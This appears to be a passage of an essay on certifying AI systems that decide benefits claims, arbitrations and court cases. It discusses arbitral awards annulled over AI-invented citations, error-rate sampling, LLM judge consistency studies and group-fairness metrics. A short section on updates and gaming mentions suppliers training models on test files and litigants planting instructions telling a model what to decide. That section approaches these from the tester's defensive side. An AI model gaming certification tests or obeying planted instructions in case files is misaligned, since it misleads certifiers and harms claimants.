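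The third step may be the most valuable, because judges seldom show the parties how they have understood the case before ruling on it. In the benefits case, such a summary would have exposed the harvest-pay mistake before the refusal. The fifth step makes the award legally a human's, but as with every drafting system, the reviewer may approve the draft without examining it closely. To assess the review, the parties would want to know how often arbitrators change the result, not just the wording. JAMS, another large arbitration provider, has been more cautious. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that JAMS offers AI transcription and has issued guidelines for cases involving AI systems.

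Arbitrus is meant to go further and decide disputes itself. Its makers include Kieffaber, who imagined the country governed by Judge.AI. In a 2025 paper promoting it to buyers, *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It.*, they claim that it is cheaper, faster and more predictable than human arbitrators, and that US courts would have to enforce its awards under the Federal Arbitration Act. Buyers could test its predictability by submitting the same dispute many times, with the facts in a different order, and counting how often the result changed. Only courts can settle whether the awards are enforceable.

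### Awards that courts have been asked to set aside

The best-known challenge concerns an arbitrator who used AI without the parties' agreement. An association of care providers in Quebec claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health authority on behalf of a member. The contract required notice within 90 days, and the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the association gave notice nearly three years late. The Quebec Superior Court set his award aside in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). This was the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

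Wolters Kluwer's commentary *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* sets out the court's reasoning. People choose arbitration partly to choose who decides, and they are entitled to expect that person to reach and explain the decision personally. Jeanniot, the arbitrator, cited authorities that did not exist. They were central to his reasoning, and he had not checked them, so the court concluded that he had in effect delegated his decision. This was a serious breach of the agreed procedure, so the parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. The court added that AI assistance or a wrong citation does not always require an award to be set aside.

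Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that the judge upheld the 90-day limit and annulled the award only because of how Jeanniot had produced it, so the next arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again. Someone who grounds authority in accuracy would call the annulment a waste of money. On the procedural view it was necessary, because the association had not yet had the decision it had bargained for. The South African majority, faced with similar errors in a court judgment, kept the order because it was right.

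The Quebec ruling leaves room for AI arbitrators. Jeanniot's fault was to replace the decision-maker the parties had chosen, and respecting their choice would also favour enforcing an award made by software they had both named. But the court also doubted that AI can exercise discretion and worried about hidden bias and public confidence, and the parties' agreement does not remove those concerns.

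In California, John LaPaglia tried to have an award overturned after losing an arbitration against Valve, a video game company. His *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025) argued that the agreement promised "a neutral arbitrator" and a statement of reasons, and that the arbitrator had delegated the job to AI. He had little evidence of this. According to *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, an account by SVAMC, a Silicon Valley arbitration centre, the arbitrator had issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, and had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing. The award also contained statements about the games industry that LaPaglia said nobody had put in evidence.

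The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces both sides' arguments. LaPaglia's lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a person or AI had written one of the paragraphs, and its answer was AI. A chatbot's guess about authorship is very weak evidence. Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's own lawyer for submitting AI-fabricated citations. In December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition because the dispute involved less than the $75,000 federal courts require in such cases. She did not rule on whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether it would have mattered.

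In the Canadian and South African cases, invented authorities revealed the excessive reliance on AI. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect it without such obvious errors. An arbitrator who let a model decide everything and then checked the citations would leave no trace of this in the award. The parties could reduce the risk by agreeing that arbitrators must disclose any use of AI and keep their prompts and the model's drafts. Arbitrators would resist handing these over because their deliberations are normally confidential. They could instead deposit them with the institution that administers the case, which would open them only if a court ordered it.

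## Can the correctness of legal decisions be measured well enough to certify?

An arbitrator's prompts and drafts could show who made a decision, but not whether it was right. Anyone who wants to authorise a system based on its measured performance needs to know whether its decisions are right, and so does a certifier who must say whether its accuracy is "appropriate". Defenders of fair procedure can reply that an error rate means little because law has no set of correct answers to check decisions against. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of case and on what the tester compares the decisions with.

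### Waiting to see what happens

Later events are the most convincing check on a legal decision, because they don't depend on another lawyer's opinion. A judge who releases a defendant before trial expects him to return to court and avoid arrest, and some months later the court knows whether he did. This makes bail decisions attractive for comparing judges with algorithms.

Nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them fail by missing court or committing a crime. An algorithm would also release 80. The judge released 70 of the same people, and seven of them failed. The judge jailed the other ten, so there is no record of how they would have behaved. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from seven to 17 failures, better or worse than the judge's 12.

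A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly avoided this problem by comparing strict New York judges with lenient ones. The researchers started with people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had jailed the riskiest of them. By their estimates, which Hasday quotes, the algorithm could have cut crime by 14.4 to 24.7 per cent at the judges' own jailing rate, or jailed 18.5 to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more crime. The comparison gives no information about defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed, and even with a complete record, people would still disagree about what bail is for.

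*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees using a few facts about each case could accurately model judges' bail decisions. If so, the objection that an algorithm would replace close attention to the individual is weaker. But modeling judges' decisions accurately does not show that the decisions are correct, and a system trained to copy them would also copy the judges' mistakes.

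Benefits agencies can check some decisions against tax records, which show by spring what each claimant earned in the previous year. In the invented case, the agency could compare its refusals with those records and find that the system had credited a fruit picker with $48,000 when she had earned $4,000. The check would come too late to help her that winter, but a certifier could use it. It would not help with claims that depend on judgment, such as whether someone had a good reason to leave a job.

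### Asking other lawyers

Hasday's proposal to score judges by how often a higher court agrees with them works only where higher courts are reliable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They estimated that about 13,000 suitable split decisions had appeared since 1950. Three leading language models of the time agreed with the majority in 46 to 54 per cent of their answers, about what chance would produce, and with one another 70 to 79 per cent of the time. These results don't establish that the models were wrong in half of the cases, because on a panel of three, one judge changing sides would have reversed the "correct" answer.

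Expert graders have trouble with the same cases. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked a legal expert to review pairs of answers in which one model had ruled for opposite sides of the same question. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in any of them, only a different weighing of the arguments. A blind panel grading opinions for persuasiveness, as Volokh suggests, might therefore pass a system that in effect decided cases at random and justified the results well. Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge from office for deciding a custody dispute by coin toss.

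For large numbers of routine decisions, the most practical yardstick is to have specialists decide a random sample of files again. Its weak point is the specialists' own mistakes. Suppose they get 5 per cent of files wrong, the officials 8 per cent and the system 5 per cent, and each decision is either a grant or a refusal. A tester who treats the specialists' answers as correct would see this:

| | True error rate | Disagreement with the specialists if everyone's mistakes are unrelated | Disagreement if the officials also make all the specialists' mistakes |
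|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 8% | 12.2% | 3% |
| System | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

If the mistakes are unrelated, both error figures are too high, but the system's is still lower. If the officials and the specialists were trained the same way and misread the same rule, the better decision-maker looks three times worse. Having two specialists decide each file separately would help a little. If they disagree on 10 per cent of files, at least one of them must be wrong on each of those files, so their average error rate is at least 5 per cent. This would not reveal mistakes they share, which is a reason to check some of the files against tax records too.

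### Files that leave out the answer

Even a perfect specialist can't decide a case correctly if the file omits a decisive fact. If a fruit picker's file shows only that she earned $4,000 in September, for example, the specialist should ask about the other eleven months.

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested whether AI systems would hold off on deciding a case when a necessary fact was missing. They worked with Colorado's labour department, which let them use its guidance for staff who decide unemployment claims. From this they wrote cases in which the claimant was clearly eligible, cases in which she was clearly ineligible, and cases that lacked a necessary fact. Four leading AI platforms received the relevant law and guidance. On average, they correctly withheld a decision in only 15 per cent of the cases that lacked a fact, and in the rest they tended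 to decide anyway.

More elaborate instructions made the systems withhold decisions even in clear cases. A checklist worked better. It makes the model list what the law requires, compare the list with the facts, and name anything missing before it decides. This raised accuracy to 89 per cent across all the cases.

Afane and colleagues point out that most legal benchmarks assume the file contains enough information. A certifier who tested only on complete files would have missed this fault. So would one who used an agency's closed files, if officials had filled the gaps by telephone and recorded the answers.

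### One system, several error rates

Even a tester who has reliable answers to check against must choose how to measure accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, give the example of an app that detects skin cancer with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well. They argue that choosing a measure, balancing it against others, choosing the test data and setting a threshold all involve judgments about which mistakes matter. They expect the forthcoming European standard on accuracy to explain how to measure and document performance but to leave most of these judgments to suppliers.

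The invented benefits system wrongly refuses 5,000 people, who make up 5 per cent of the 100,000 claimants, 25 per cent of the 20,000 people it refuses, and 5.9 per cent of the 85,000 people entitled to the money. All three figures are accurate, and a supplier would naturally advertise the lowest. A system that approved everybody would have no wrongful refusals, so a certificate also needs a limit on payments to people who aren't entitled.

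### How well humans do

Agencies that re-examine their own decisions often find many errors. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 nearly half of food assistance refusals in the United States were improper or lacked adequate notice. Because the figure combines these two problems, it does not show how many eligible people were refused. The Department of Agriculture also collects quality-control data on payment errors, and researchers have begun using it to test software, as in the simulation study *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026).

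Disagreement between judges is harder to measure because two judges rarely decide the same case. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that recruiting real judges for a controlled experiment proved impractical, so it simulates individual judges with models trained on their past rulings. Holger Spamann and his colleagues, however, have twice recruited real judges for such experiments.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges an appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the materials made the defendant sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges'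 written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

In the later experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. As Klerman and Spamann describe the design, they varied three things:

- the court was in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule, or in South Dakota, which has an open standard;
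- the accident happened in Kansas while the parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse;
- the sympathetic party was the plaintiff or the defendant.

The fixed rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened, while the open standard asks which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In a summary in Lutzi (2023), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, they added that decisions were less predictable than they expected even under a seemingly clear rule, and that they detected some bias towards plaintiffs.

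### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated both experiments with language models. They gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of the 31 federal judges in the original study. Unlike the judges, the model followed precedent and took no account of sympathy, much as law students had in the same exercise. To try to make it behave more like a judge, Posner and Saran asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy, but it went on treating sympathy as legally irrelevant.

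Their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used the car accident case. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time under both the fixed rule and the open standard, but some other models did not. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report of a lecture by Posner.

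Each experiment used a single case with small variations, so a perfect score shows that a model can apply one body of law to one set of facts, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate for a court's whole caseload. Klerman and Spamann had also published their experiment years before GPT-5 existed, so the model may have been trained on it.

### Mistake or judgment

Posner suspects that if experienced judges depart from the rules and students don't, the judges have learned something, so he does not conclude that the machines are better judges. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in the lecture. In his view, a language model learns the "official story" of law from published opinions, which present every result as the product of rules and leave out much of what judges do, including softening a rule that would work badly. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the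 law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann had done, but it acknowledges that a judge applying an open standard may be using the discretion it gives.

The reply is that parties are entitled to the law as it stands, and a judge who quietly ignores it takes a power that belongs to the legislature. The judges in the war crimes experiment also did not write down what had apparently moved them, so nobody could contest it. If a defendant's good character was a proper reason, they could have said so and let an appeal court consider it.

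The evidence only partly supports Posner's view. The war crimes results fit the idea that judges temper rules with mercy, but the car accident results don't, because the judges there did not favour the sympathetic party. Their departures from the rule look more like confusion, with some bias towards plaintiffs, so it would be odd to require software to reproduce them.

Certifiers can narrow the dispute by asking whether the law gives the decision-maker any discretion. An income limit gives none, so an official who ignores it out of kindness has made an error that a tester can count. But if a statute lets an agency waive a repayment that would cause hardship, a system that never waives one has misapplied the law, however consistent it is. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, doubt that we want strict rule-following in many cases. They may be right about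 the disputes that reach federal judges, but benefits offices decide a great many claims on age, residence and income.

### The same case, a different answer

The models were perfectly consistent on the car accident, but not on harder cases. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put each of their 500 split appeals 20 times to each of three models that are now old, using identical wording and the settings that should make the answers least random. Claude 3.5 picked different winners on different runs for 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o for 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4 per cent. All three were inconsistent on only 24 questions, so the inconsistency depended more on the model than on the case.

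Newer models still sometimes change their decisions when the order of the arguments is swapped. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had four language models write arguments for each side and 20 others, or the same ones with different settings, act as judges. Swapping the order of the arguments changed the winner in 11 per cent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent judge, and 58 per cent with a small version of GPT-5, the least consistent.

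They also measured how far the advocate's skill mattered. A judge ought to be open to argument, but the result should not depend on who could afford the better lawyer. Each advocate argued both sides of the cases, so over many trials skill is the main reason one would win more than half the time. The stronger advocates won 58 to 71 per cent of the time on average, and with some judges the strongest beat the weakest in over 90 per cent of trials. A low win rate for the stronger advocate can also mean that the judge is guessing, which is probably why the small GPT-5 model seemed the hardest to sway.

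Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, turned this into a general test, using Chinese criminal cases. A tester changes irrelevant details, such as the defendant's wealth or the order of the facts, to check that the decision stays the same, and legally relevant ones, such as intent, to check that it changes. They found that existing legal models reacted to irrelevant changes and confused similar offences. Their own system did better by using language models to extract the facts and a logic program to check them against the conditions in the statute. A certifier could run this kind of test without knowing the right answer to every original case. In a benefits case, for example, the decision should stay the same if the claimant's name is replaced but change substantially if eleven months without pay are added.

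Human judges have similar weaknesses. Wills, who tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 for such effects, notes that the order of evidence influences judges too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) compares people and language models on questions about the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer, and three language models were 19.7 to 24.1 points away, so the models were about as far from the average as one person picked at random. Matching a random person is a reasonable standard where people legitimately disagree, but courts don't usually rely on one random person to interpret a statute.

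Consistency also does not guarantee correctness. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in wording, but that its answers about meaning did not correlate well with people's. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. That paper concerns the interpretation of disputed words, and its conclusion does not obviously extend to calculations such as adding up a year's wages.

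### How many files a certifier needs

Suppose specialists decide 1,000 randomly chosen claims again and find 50 wrongful refusals by the system. The best estimate of its error rate is 5 per cent. Chance could have made the sample slightly lucky or unlucky, so the usual 95 per cent range is:

5% ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000), or roughly 3.6 to 6.4 per cent.

That is enough to say that the system probably does better than the officials' 8 per cent, but not to certify that its true error rate is below 5 per cent. For that, the specialists would have to find no more than 38 errors.

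The sample would hold only about 60 seasonal workers. If the system had wrongly refused 30 of them, the range for its error rate would be 37 to 63 per cent, far above the officials' 8 per cent. If the supplier then improved the system and the next sample had six errors in 60, or 10 per cent, the range would be about 2 to 18 per cent, too wide to tell whether seasonal workers now do better or worse than they did with officials. The tester could narrow the range to between 7 and 13 per cent by drawing 500 of the 1,000 files from seasonal workers.

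A supplier might prefer a shorter test in which the system must make no mistakes. If the true error rate were 5 per cent, the chance of getting *n* files right in a row would be 0.95 to the power of *n*. This falls below 5 per cent at 59 files, so 59 correct decisions out of 59 are enough to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 5 per cent.

| Error rate to rule out | Files needed, with no errors |
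|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The short test needs few files, but it often fails systems that meet the 5 per cent limit. A system with a true error rate of 4 per cent has only a 9 per cent chance of getting through 59 files without a mistake. Even a system with a 1 per cent error rate would fail almost half the time. Both calculations assume that the files are a random sample and that the specialists are right.

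### Updates and gaming

These figures apply only to the version that the specialists tested. During Suttle and Lillis's study, Google withdrew one of the models, and they had to rerun part of the experiment on its successor. An agency could face the same problem while a certificate is in force. If the supplier changed the model every month and the tester drew 1,000 fresh files each time, at half an hour a file, the checks would take 6,000 hours a year, or the work of between three and four full-time staff. Running the new version on the old files takes almost no staff time, because the specialists have already decided them. But the more often a supplier sees its results on the same files, the less those results show about how the system will perform on new ones.

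Repeated attempts make a pass less reliable as evidence, even if each attempt uses fresh files. A system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 59-file test by luck. If a supplier submitted 20 versions with that error rate, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would pass. A certifier should therefore count every attempt and publish the failures.

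Suppliers can also train a model on the test files, or on files so similar that it learns the test. Someone else can prevent this by choosing the files after the supplier has frozen the version to be tested, and keeping them secret. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* suggests that an independent public body, perhaps the US standards agency NIST, could run legal benchmarks where funding allows.

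The parties will also adapt. Chen and colleagues included files with emotional framing, invented authorities and instructions telling the model what to decide. Once a debt collector learns which phrases help it win, it will put them in every claim, and the files that arrive after certification will no longer resemble those in the test. So the tester has to keep sampling live files for as long as the system is in use.

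### A study that could settle the question

No published experiment has yet compared a current system with an agency's own officials on a large random sample of live claims, with independently checked answers. For the benefits agency, such a study could work like this:

1. The supplier freezes a version, and an independent tester draws 1,000 new claims, with extra files from groups the agency already worries about.
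2. Officials decide the claims as usual. The system decides the same claims separately, several times each, with the documents in a different order.
3. Two specialists, who don't know who decided what, decide each claim afresh. They may telephone the claimant, and a third specialist settles disagreements.
4. The tester compares the officials and the system with the specialists' answers, and later with tax records, against limits that the agency published beforehand.
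5. The agency corrects every wrongful refusal it finds.

At half an hour a file, the specialists' work would take about 1,000 hours, not counting time spent on telephone calls and disagreements. The result could settle whether the system makes fewer mistakes than the officials on claims like these. It should hold for other decisions that depend on clear rules and checkable facts, such as undisputed debts, filing deadlines and most tests of income or residence.

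Vaguer standards, such as whether someone had "good cause" to leave a job, need a different pass mark. The tester could measure how often two specialists disagree and require the system to disagree with them no more often. Such a certificate would mean that the system is as good as another competent specialist, but not that its decisions are correct.

In bail cases, a study can measure crime and missed hearings among defendants whom some judge released, but it can only put bounds on what those rates would have been for the rest. Learning more would require a trial that released some defendants at random, and few courts would agree to one. For appeals that divide experienced judges, no sample size would help, because there are no agreed answers to sample. A tester could still certify that a system gives the same ruling when the order of the arguments is swapped, and that it changes its ruling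 when a material fact changes. Posner said in his lecture that for the closest calls he would rather have a person than a language model toss the coin, because people could then argue with the choice.

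## Can equal treatment of groups be certified with a number?

Deciding by coin toss would treat seasonal workers the same as everyone else, but it would refuse about half of each group, including half of those entitled to the money. A certificate of equal treatment therefore has to specify which figure is equal, and it is of little use unless it also includes a measure of how good the decisions are.

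### Three figures to compare

Testers mostly compare groups on three figures. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets a particular result, such as a refusal. An error rate is the share of people who should have got one result who instead got the other, such as the share of entitled claimants whom the system refuses. Precision is the share of a system's positive results that are correct, so it measures how far an official can rely on a refusal or a fraud flag.

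In the invented benefits case, assuming the system never pays anyone who isn't entitled, the figures are:

| | Seasonal workers | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: refusals among all claimants | 3,500 of 6,000 (58%) | 16,500 of 94,000 (18%) |
| Error rate: refusals among entitled claimants | 3,000 of 5,500 (55%) | 2,000 of 79,500 (2.5%) |
| Precision: correct refusals among all refusals | 500 of 3,500 (14%) | 14,500 of 16,500 (88%) |

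The error rates are slightly higher than the 50 and 2.1 per cent in earlier tables because they exclude claimants who had no right to the money. All three figures reveal the harvest-pay mistake, so a certifier could use any of them. The choice of figure matters more when groups differ in what the system is meant to detect.

### The COMPAS dispute

This problem became famous through COMPAS, the reoffending score at issue in *State v. Loomis*. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. It counted medium and high scores together as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind these figures:

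| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, both did the arithmetic correctly. ProPublica concluded from the middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, while Northpointe pointed to precision, in the last row, which was about the same for both groups.

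The difference in error rates leads to unequal sentences if courts punish people for their scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when everyone above a cut-off gets the same extra time, the average difference this creates between two groups' sentences equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in the shares of each group scoring above the cut-off. If a medium or high score added six months, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve about 1.3 months more, on average, than white defendants who also would not be.

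Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a mistake in applying the two-year cut-off to ProPublica's data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake hardly affected the error rates, but it distorted precision, the figure on which Northpointe relied. All these figures also count arrests rather than crimes committed.

### Why the figures conflict

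Chouldechova proved that a tool with equal precision for two groups cannot also have equal error rates if the groups' base rates differ. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that has the thing the tool is looking for. The true positive rate is the share of those people the tool catches, and the false positive rate is the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. They are linked by this equation:

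false positive rate = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × true positive rate

The formula can be derived by counting. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to flag possible fraud in two groups of 1,000 claimants, and both precision and the true positive rate are 80 per cent in each group. In group A, half the claimants are committing fraud. The software catches 400 of those 500 and, since one flag in five is wrong, also flags 100 honest people. In group B, a fifth are committing fraud. The software catches 160 of those 200 and flags 40 honest people.

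| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Honest claims flagged | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An honest person in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. The agency could reduce group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent while keeping precision at 80 per cent, but it would then catch only 100 of that group's 500 frauds. It could instead raise group B's rate to 20 per cent, but that would mean flagging 120 more honest people without benefiting anyone.

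By the same formula, 16 points of the 21-point COMPAS gap were unavoidable. If the tool had performed equally well for both groups, with its overall precision of 61 per cent and true positive rate of 63 per cent, 42 per cent of Black defendants and 26 per cent of white defendants who were not rearrested would still have scored medium or high. The other five points came from differences in how the tool performed for each group.

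The conflict disappears if base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes, and it shrinks as the tool improves. If precision and the true positive rate were both 99 per cent, the false positive rates in the fraud example would be 1 per cent and 0.25 per cent. A system might be that accurate when decisions depend on checkable facts, such as a year's income, so the conflict there could be small. Nobody can predict rearrest that well, so the conflict will persist for tools like COMPAS.

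### Does an unequal error rate show unfairness?

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as the measure of fairness. An invented example shows why someone might agree. Suppose 60 per cent of claims with a missing payslip are fraudulent, against 10 per cent of the rest, and an agency flags every claim with a missing payslip. If half of the claims in one group lack a payslip, the agency will flag 31 per cent of that group's honest claimants. If a fifth lack one in another group, it will flag 10 per cent. The rates differ even though the agency applied the same sensible rule to everybody and never considered which group anyone belonged to.

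Honest claimants in the first group still face three times the risk of investigation, perhaps only because employers in their trade don't issue payslips. The gap doesn't show whether a missing payslip is a fair reason to investigate someone, but it gives the agency reason to find out. If the agency also investigated the first group more often in the past, its base rate may be distorted, because it would have detected a larger share of that group's fraud.

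For benefit refusals, the best measure of equal treatment is the share of entitled people in each group who are wrongly refused. A fruit picker who meets the legal conditions has the same right to the money however many other fruit pickers qualify. Equal refusal rates would be a poor goal because the share of people who qualify can differ between groups.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known legal number comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment law, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a hiring test passes 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 75 per cent, so the employer has to justify the test.

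The ratio depends on whether the tester counts approvals or refusals. An agency that refused 2 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another would approve 98 and 90 per cent. The ratio of approvals is 92 per cent, so the agency would pass easily while refusing one group five times as often as the other.

A tool can also fail the rule even if it is equally reliable for both groups. In the fraud example, the software leaves 50 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B unflagged, a ratio of 62.5 per cent. To reach 80 per cent by changing only group A's results, the agency would have to flag at most 360 people in that group instead of 500. At the same precision, it would miss 112 more frauds.

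The rule is used to spot cases under disparate-impact law, which covers neutral-looking practices that harm one group more than another. The Supreme Court read this kind of liability into Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, in 1971, and Congress added it to the statute in 1991. A worker must identify the practice that causes the disparity. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity, and the worker can reply that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

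The federal government has largely turned against this approach. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the commission's guidelines were unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. The office cited the case of New Haven, Connecticut, which lost in the Supreme Court for discarding the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better. In the office's view, disparate impact should lead to liability only where it strongly suggests intentional discrimination.

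OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its hiring rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the EEOC's proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to stop requiring employers to file reports on the race and sex of their staff, which would make disparities harder to find.

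The statute has not changed, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that workers can still sue. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues for keeping this protection in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the law's basic question, whether a screening device measures what the job requires, suits AI tools well because even the employer may be unable to explain why a tool rejected someone.

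Benefit claimants have less protection than job applicants. The Constitution forbids intentional discrimination by government but not unintended differences in outcome. Since 2001, private individuals have been unable to sue recipients of federal money over unintended racial disparities. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the ban on such disparities from its rules for those recipients, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program expects other agencies to follow. If a state's benefits system wrongly refused one ethnic group far more often than another, a claimant would probably have to prove that the state intended the disparity, or rely on due process.

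### European duties to look for bias

EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one ethnic origin, for example, at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Statistics can prove the disadvantage, but judges decide how large a gap is enough. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice considered a British employment rule that 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women could satisfy, and thought this difference did not look considerable enough on its face.

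Seasonal workers are not a protected group, but they may overlap with one. If 4,000 of the 6,000 belonged to an ethnic minority with 10,000 claimants, the system would wrongly refuse about 21 per cent of the minority and 3 per cent of everyone else, even though it holds no data on ethnicity. The agency would struggle to call the harvest-pay rule necessary, since it could ask claimants for twelve months' pay instead.

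The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and correct it. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that the Act contains no quantifiable measures of fairness and that the resulting legal uncertainty would deter investment. The overdue European standards could supply such measures.

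A provider can't compare ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, which data protection law treats as sensitive. Under Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, providers may use such data to find and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must record why they needed it, control access strictly, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Agencies that use high-risk systems may do the same, as may providers and users of other AI systems, but the article doesn't require them to look for bias.

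Article 4a also forbids letting other parties access the sensitive data. That protects claimants, but it seems to prevent an outside certifier from checking the figures directly. The certifier might have to write the test and watch the provider run it.

English law makes the public body that uses a system responsible for checking it for bias. South Wales Police scanned the faces of people in public places and compared them with a list of wanted people, and Ed Bridges, a campaigner in Cardiff, sued. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against the force on several grounds. One was that it had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to give proper thought to eliminating discrimination. The force had never tried to find out, directly or through an independent check, whether the software was biased by race or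 sex. The court found it understandable that the supplier had kept its training data secret, but held that this did not excuse the force. It also held that having officers check each match before acting on it was not enough.

The force lost because it had not checked whether the software was biased, even though nobody had clearly shown that it was. A benefits agency in England that bought a system on the supplier's assurance would be in the same position. But the court set no limit on how large a gap between groups may be. A body that investigated carefully, found a gap and had good reasons to continue might satisfy this duty, though it could still face a claim for indirect discrimination.

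### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but sets no maximum disparity between groups. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using these tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor must calculate impact ratios for race, sex and combinations of the two by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers don't have to act if the audit finds a disparity, and that they decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

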